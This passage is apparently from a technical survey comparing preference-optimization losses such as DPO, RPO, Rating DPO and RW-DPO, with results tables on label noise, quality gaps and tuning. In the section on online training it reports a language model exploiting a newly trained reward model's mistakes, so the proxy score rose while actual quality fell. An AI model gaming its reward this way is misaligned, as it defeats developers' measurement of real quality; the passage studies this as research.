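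One comparison isn't enough to determine a prompt's noise scale, q. Suppose the margin m is 1 and the whole-residual value (z − m)/q is also 1. Then the gap z could be 2 with q = 1, or 3 with q = 2, or infinitely many other combinations. Three responses to the same prompt can be enough, because the A–C gap must equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, but the margins don't have to add up that way. If all three margins are 1, adding the whole-residual values for A–B and B–C and subtracting the one for A–C cancels the unknown gaps and leaves −1/q. If the A–C margin were 2, everything would cancel and q would remain unknown.

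Preference datasets almost never contain enough comparisons for this calculation. Excluding pairs that compare a response with itself, the margins met the required condition for only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 training prompts and none of HelpSteer2's. Even for those 12, the labels don't directly give the whole-residual values the calculation needs.

Khorasani and colleagues instead predict the scale from the prompt. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, leaving out a different group each time. They then measure z for each pilot on the prompts that pilot didn't see. A small network learns to give a larger q to prompts where z tends to fall short of the margin and a smaller q to prompts where z tends to exceed it. They keep q between 0.5 and 2 and hold the network fixed while training the final model.

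A large q may therefore reflect a difficult prompt or a weak pilot model, not only noisy annotators. Response length can also affect q, because z adds up changes over every token. Khorasani and colleagues prove that if two prompts have the same average response length and the same average change per token, the prompt whose responses vary more in length gets a larger q. Their strongest method avoids this problem by dividing each response's log probability ratio by its number of tokens before computing the reward gap.

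The results below are for a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a reward model compared each model's responses with a DPO model's. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rates are corrected for length.

| Method | Strength margin | Length normalization | Learned scale | HelpSteer3, against DPO | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
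| DPO | No | No | No | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Proportional margin | Yes | No | No | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Whole-residual | Yes | No | Yes | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Length-normalized margin | Yes | Yes | No | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Length-normalized whole-residual | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The margin alone seems to have contributed little, since its modest gain on HelpSteer3 didn't carry over to AlpacaEval. Length normalization added about two points on each test. Adding the learned scale to the length-normalized method gave the largest improvement, raising win rates by 8.8 and 3.8 points, but without length normalization the scale added only about one point on each test. This fits the theory that differences in length distort the scale, although the whole-residual run used a scale learned from smaller pilot models.

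The experiments can't fully separate the effect of length normalization from that of margins, because no run added only length normalization to ordinary DPO. SimPO is the closest comparison. It also normalizes for length, but it has a constant margin and no reference model. It won 58.9% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons and 15.3% of the AlpacaEval ones.

It is also unclear whether estimating noise produced the gains. In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues trained networks to predict annotators' disagreement from the prompt. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual disagreement, yet a one-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting scale still won 56% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts. The pilots for the larger model took 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model. The main results also come from a single random seed.

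### Doubting the label

The label can be wrong too, and outside scores aren't the only way to detect that. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. The probability of the observed label becomes

$$w\,\sigma(z)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-z)$$

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss, w = 0.5 removes the pair's effect, and w = 0 reverses the label. The method, RW-DPO, starts from a model trained with DPO. It keeps w = 1 for pairs where the model's ranking matches the label or only mildly contradicts it, and lowers w when the contradiction is stronger. It then trains the model further and updates the weights. A penalty on low weights levels off, so a strong enough contradiction can reduce w to zero.

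Close pairs limit what any such method can do. Suppose someone knew a pair's true gap, Δ, and thought the label was as likely to be flipped as not. After seeing the label, they would still guess wrong about whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), which is 38% for the close pair and 5% for the clear one. Luo and colleagues show that identifying every flipped label among n pairs requires gaps of around log n. For 20,000 pairs, that is a gap of about 9.9, at which the better response would win 99.995% of comparisons.

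To test the method, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped some of the labels at random. These are win rates against DPO models trained on the original labels:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | not applicable | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
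| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, the method from Cho and colleagues that can also reverse labels, held up equally well. But RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and it did the same to 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of their advantage may come from limiting how strongly the model fits the data in general.

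RW-DPO relies on the model's own judgment, which makes systematic errors harder to catch. If most labels favor longer responses, the model may learn to favor them too and then rate those labels as reliable. In simulations, RW-DPO reduced the error in the learned preferences by 40% compared with DPO when labels were flipped at random, but only by 21% when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature.

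### Do quality scores bring back the reward model's errors?

Gap-aware losses may bring back the reward-model errors that DPO was meant to avoid by not using a separate reward model. This risk is smaller in offline training than in reinforcement learning, where the language model can drift toward odd text that the reward model overrates. Offline training uses scores only for responses in a fixed dataset, so the language model can't get inflated scores by generating new ones.

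Defenders of using the quality gap can also reply that DPO's labels often come from the same source as the scores. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores already determine which response is preferred, so using the gap doesn't introduce a new judge. But it does add the judge's errors about how much better a response is to the errors about which one is better that are already in the labels.

Those extra errors don't always make training worse. Suppose a judge's score gap equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the close pair, the judge picks the wrong winner 31% of the time. The score gap averages 0.64 when the judge is wrong and 1.01 when it is right. DPO pushes equally hard in both cases, whereas a loss with a target gap aims for a smaller separation, on average, when the judge is wrong.

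A large bias in the judge has the opposite effect. Suppose the shorter response is better by 0.5, but the judge adds 3 points to the longer one and so scores it 2.5 higher. DPO treats this like any other wrong label, but a gap-aware loss treats the pair as nearly clear-cut and gives it more influence than an accurately scored near-tie.

The defenders' reply doesn't apply when people supply the labels and a reward model supplies the quality gaps, because the scores introduce errors that the labels may not contain. Rho, whose MADPO uses a reward model in this way, proves that the method tolerates some error in the scores, but acknowledges that it hasn't been tested on more diverse and noisier preference data. When people supply both the labels and the preference strengths, as in HelpSteer3, the objection doesn't apply, though the strengths may still reflect the annotators' habits.

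## Do losses that use the gap beat well-tuned DPO?

When a loss that uses quality scores performs poorly, either the loss or the scores could be the cause. In 2025, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA, who generalized reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), avoided this problem by using the same reward model to score the training responses, pick the winners, supply the quality gaps and grade the finished models. Its scores were therefore correct by definition.

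### A test with perfect scores

Sun and colleagues started with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. Each model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The highest-scoring response was labeled as preferred and a random one as dispreferred. The researchers trained on these pairs for one pass with each loss. They then used the reward model to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's, on 1,024 new prompts of the same kind and on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

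The table shows win rates against the starting model. "RPO" in the table refers to the original version, which uses the KL divergence. The squared-error version is equivalent to reward distillation.

| Loss | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
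| RPO | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Squared error | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

DPO and RPO are effectively tied at 8 billion parameters. Each figure averages three runs, the 95% intervals overlap, and the order reverses between the two sets of prompts. At 70 billion parameters, DPO leads by 3.0 points on one set and 1.3 on the other, but each method had only one run, and sampling error from using 1,024 prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.2 points. The squared-error loss trails DPO by 7 to 10 points in every comparison. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made little difference to RPO or the squared-error loss.

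These conditions should have favored RPO, because it had the exact gaps while DPO had only the labels. The setup also made differences easier to see than a standard benchmark would. In one of the team's runs, the reward model's scores rose steadily during training while MT-Bench scores mostly fluctuated.

DPO may have done well because the team trained on each pair only once and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Both choices limit how far training can push z on a close pair. The two losses may also have been more alike than they look, because the team tried values of RPO's scale factor η high enough to make RPO behave almost like DPO.

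The preferred response was always the best of several samples, so the test had few pairs like those in UltraFeedback where even the preferred response is poor. It also can't show how RPO performs when the scores are wrong, or whether people would agree that the responses improved. It didn't include losses with a margin or weight based on the gap. Sun and colleagues conclude that DPO, SimPO and RPO perform similarly when well tuned, but they recommend RPO for offline training.

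### Rating DPO on ordinary benchmarks

Viano and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in 2026 for Rating DPO, which subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from z. They trained Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models with seven or eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

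Rating DPO did best in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the others. The maximum-likelihood version did best in two, and RPO in one. The best method in every combination therefore used both labels and measured gaps. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only the labels, did worse, as did distillation, which uses only the ratings.

The theory behind the method also predicts an advantage. Let R be the largest possible reward, in Bradley–Terry units, and V the variance of the noise in the ratings. For the maximum-likelihood version, Viano and colleagues prove an error bound in which the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to the smaller of

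$$e^{R}R^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^2+V$$

The left-hand expression is the guarantee from labels alone, and the right-hand one is what ratings add. Accurate ratings remove an exponential dependence on the range of rewards. If V is close to zero, labels alone need about 20 times as many pairs as ratings when R = 3, and about 400 times as many when R = 6. If the ratings are very noisy, the bound reduces to the one for labels alone.

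The theorem only compares guarantees, though, and real training can do much better than its guarantee. It also ignores optimization and assumes that the ratings are right on average. The same proof technique gives distillation a bound that grows with R² + V. The scores in NVIDIA's test had no noise, which should have been ideal for distillation, but it was the weakest of the pairwise losses. In practice, how a loss handles large gaps may matter more than the statistical advantage of knowing their size.

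### Weights and margins for known errors

A third comparison tested the two uses of the gap separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences: Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning*, trained models to describe how people in videos move their arms and legs. People had checked the preferred captions. Each dispreferred caption was a copy with one kind of error added, so the team knew the error's severity without asking a judge. The severity S was 0.5 for leaving out which hand someone used, 1 for omitting a movement, 1.5 for swapping left and right, and 2 for inventing an action.

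Their loss, GM-DPO, has both a weight and a margin:

$$-(1+0.1\,S)\,\log\sigma(z-0.2\,S)$$

The adjustments are small, with margins from 0.1 to 0.4 and weights from 1.05 to 1.2. At the first training step, they scale the gradient for an invented action only about 1.3 times as much as for a missing hand. The table shows scores on the team's own test, which runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts points for false claims.

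| Loss | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | LLaVA-2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.04 | 19.66 | 22.69 |
| Weight only | 12.29 | 19.93 | 23.77 |
| Margin only | 13.20 | 20.07 | 24.55 |
| Weight and margin | 14.06 | 23.06 | 25.40 |

The margin helped more than the weight on every model, whereas NVIDIA found the opposite for most of its HelpSteer2 reward models. Using both worked best. The full method beat DPO in all nine paired runs, three for each model, so this result is better replicated than most of the evidence for gap-aware losses.

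But the study had no run with a constant margin or weight, so it doesn't show that matching them to the severity helped. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further controls. A larger weight also makes the preference loss count for more relative to the supervised loss that they added to every method, and a constant weight above 1 would do the same.

The task was also unusually well suited to a loss that uses a measured gap. Swapping "left" and "right" barely changes a caption's text but makes it false, and the test penalized errors on the same scale used in training. The advantage nearly disappeared on general video benchmarks. GM-DPO scored 0.4 to 0.7 points above DPO on Video-MME, a test of video understanding, and at most 0.2 points above it on POPE, which checks whether models report objects that aren't there.

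### Why the results conflict

Tuning is probably the biggest problem. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best combination beat the worst by about 295 Elo points (an 84.5% win rate). DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points (a 73.3% win rate), and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. The best settings also changed with model size and dataset, so a published default is a poor guide to what DPO can do in a new experiment.

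Viano and colleagues used such defaults for most methods, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For Rating DPO, they used the β₁ that had scored best in their AlpacaEval runs on Zephyr. Their runs with other values of β₁ suggest that DPO was a weak baseline. At β₁ = 1, the margin is only a tenth of the rating gap, so the loss is close to plain DPO. The model trained this way won 11.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 15.1% before preference training, while the model trained with the chosen β₁ won 23.4%. Adding the ratings can act like halving β, so a fair test would also have tried DPO with a smaller β.

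Their experiments on smaller models are more convincing in this respect, because the team retuned the baselines. At 135 million parameters, RPO and a rating-based version of IPO did best, followed by Rating DPO. At 1.7 billion, Rating DPO was clearly ahead. The maximum-likelihood version beat DPO and distillation at every size. However, they compared each method at its best epoch, chosen by its win rate against the starting model.

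Validation loss, the loss on held-out pairs, can't replace this kind of tuning. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation loss, they got a model that was, on average, about halfway between the best and worst available. For their smallest model, those settings were the worst for chat. The best learning rate also depended on the goal. At four billion parameters, the best rate for chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best rate for tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

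Changing the judge seems to affect methods' scores more than their ranking. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced one judge model with another, the two judges' rankings of nine settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its responses were too similar in quality to rank. The two judges could still share a bias. Absolute scores are harder to compare. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open multilingual model, warns against comparing its tuning runs with its final results because different models judged them.

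Response length can change a score by more than the choice of loss does. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates with and without a correction for length, for a length-normalized version of DPO with and without a regularization term:

| Model and version | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no regularization | 16.5% | 20.2% |
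| Mistral 7B, regularization | 18.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no regularization | 30.6% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, regularization | 31.8% | 29.4% |

Correcting for length raises Mistral's scores by almost four points and lowers Llama's by more than two, while the two versions of the loss differ by less than two points. NVIDIA calculates its win rates directly from reward-model scores, without correcting for length.

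Single training runs are another source of conflicting results. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using DPO and 19 other preference losses with five random seeds each. DPO's accuracy averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much noise, two single runs of the same method would differ by about 2.6 points on average, which is more than many of the gains papers report for gap-aware losses.

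None of the other losses beat DPO significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The test could have missed a real difference, since the top loss scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and still fell short of the significance threshold. Most of these losses change the shape of the loss function without adding a measured quality gap, so the result is only indirect evidence about gap-aware training.

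Only SimPO did significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, but its settings may explain this. Li lists β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, which together set a target difference of 5 in average log probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses. With the settings that Meng and colleagues recommend, the target is well under 1. In Li's comparison at seven billion parameters, SimPO scored higher than DPO, at 85.8% against 83.9%.

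### Scoring new responses during training

Scores have a more direct influence in online training. Sun and colleagues ran RPO and the squared error online, with four responses per prompt. They did so once with the original reward model, which also graded the results, and once with a new reward model trained only on the preference data. These are win rates against the starting model on the chat prompts:

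| Training | Source of scores | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RPO | Original reward model | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO | Original reward model | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online squared error | Original reward model | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO | Newly trained reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online squared error | Newly trained reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the original reward model, training online improved RPO by more than eight points at both model sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model needed at most 250 updates, covering 13% of the prompts. RPO was also more stable than the squared error, which crashed in several runs. But the team didn't try DPO online, so the results don't show whether RPO needs the gap's size to do well there or would do just as well with win–loss labels.

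Online training with the newly trained reward model did far worse than offline DPO, which had win rates of 70.5% and 81.7% on the same prompts. During training, the new reward model's scores kept rising while the original reward model's scores fell, because the language model was learning to exploit the new reward model's mistakes. A developer who has only preference labels therefore can't assume that training a reward model and using it for online training will recover the missing quality gaps.

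Automatic checks avoid the problem where they are available. In Li's experiments at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, online reinforcement learning reached 58.0% on school mathematics, compared with 49.1% for DPO in a separate set of runs. On MATH, a harder test, the five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

Much of the benefit of online training may come from fresh responses, which offline methods can also use if developers collect new pairs between rounds. In NVIDIA's tests, the smaller model's win rate rose over three rounds of offline DPO from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. For the larger model, offline RPO reached 90.3% after three rounds and online RPO reached 90.1%. The later rounds also added new prompts, so fresh responses don't explain the whole gain. Still, repeating DPO raised the win rate by much more than any difference between DPO and RPO within a single round.

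### What developers of open models use

According to *When Data is the Algorithm*, DPO is the most widely adopted method for preference-based training because it is simple and efficient. Recent technical reports mostly support this, although many developers now divide each response's implicit reward by its length. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) both use this length-normalized DPO with β = 5 and no term for the quality gap.

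Suppose training lowers the log probability of every token by 0.01 in a preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 500. The totals fall by 1 and 5, so ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 gives z = 0.4, as if the model had learned to favor the shorter response. With per-token averages, z is zero. The larger β mostly compensates for the division, since 5 divided by 500 tokens is 0.01 per token. Normalization removes an effect of length from z but doesn't add information about how much better one response is.

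*Thomson* (2026) adds a supervised loss to length-normalized DPO to stop preferred responses from losing probability. In the first of two DPO stages, it varies the strength of this term between datasets, because some preferred responses are better examples to imitate than others. Every pair within a dataset still gets the same adjustment for quality.

Other developers account for the quality gap through the data they choose. Following Geng and colleagues, Instella-MoE's developers used DPO on one of Olmo 3's datasets, which pairs responses from a large and a small Qwen model (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). Their first attempt made the model less accurate, even though the loss converged. They fixed this by turning off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network, without changing the preference loss.

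Mistral put measured quality into the loss when it trained *Ministral 3* (2026). It used online DPO with a reward model that compares two responses and estimates the probability that each is better. Those probabilities replace the win–loss label, so the loss has a finite target for each pair, as in RPO and MMPO. Mistral also adjusted the reward model's confidence to make the probabilities more accurate. It reports that online training aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline training did, but it doesn't report separately how much replacing the labels with probabilities helped.

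*Apertus* (2025) instead uses a length-normalized version of QRPO, which gives each response its own target. Its developers first compared QRPO with DPO. The two did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter model.
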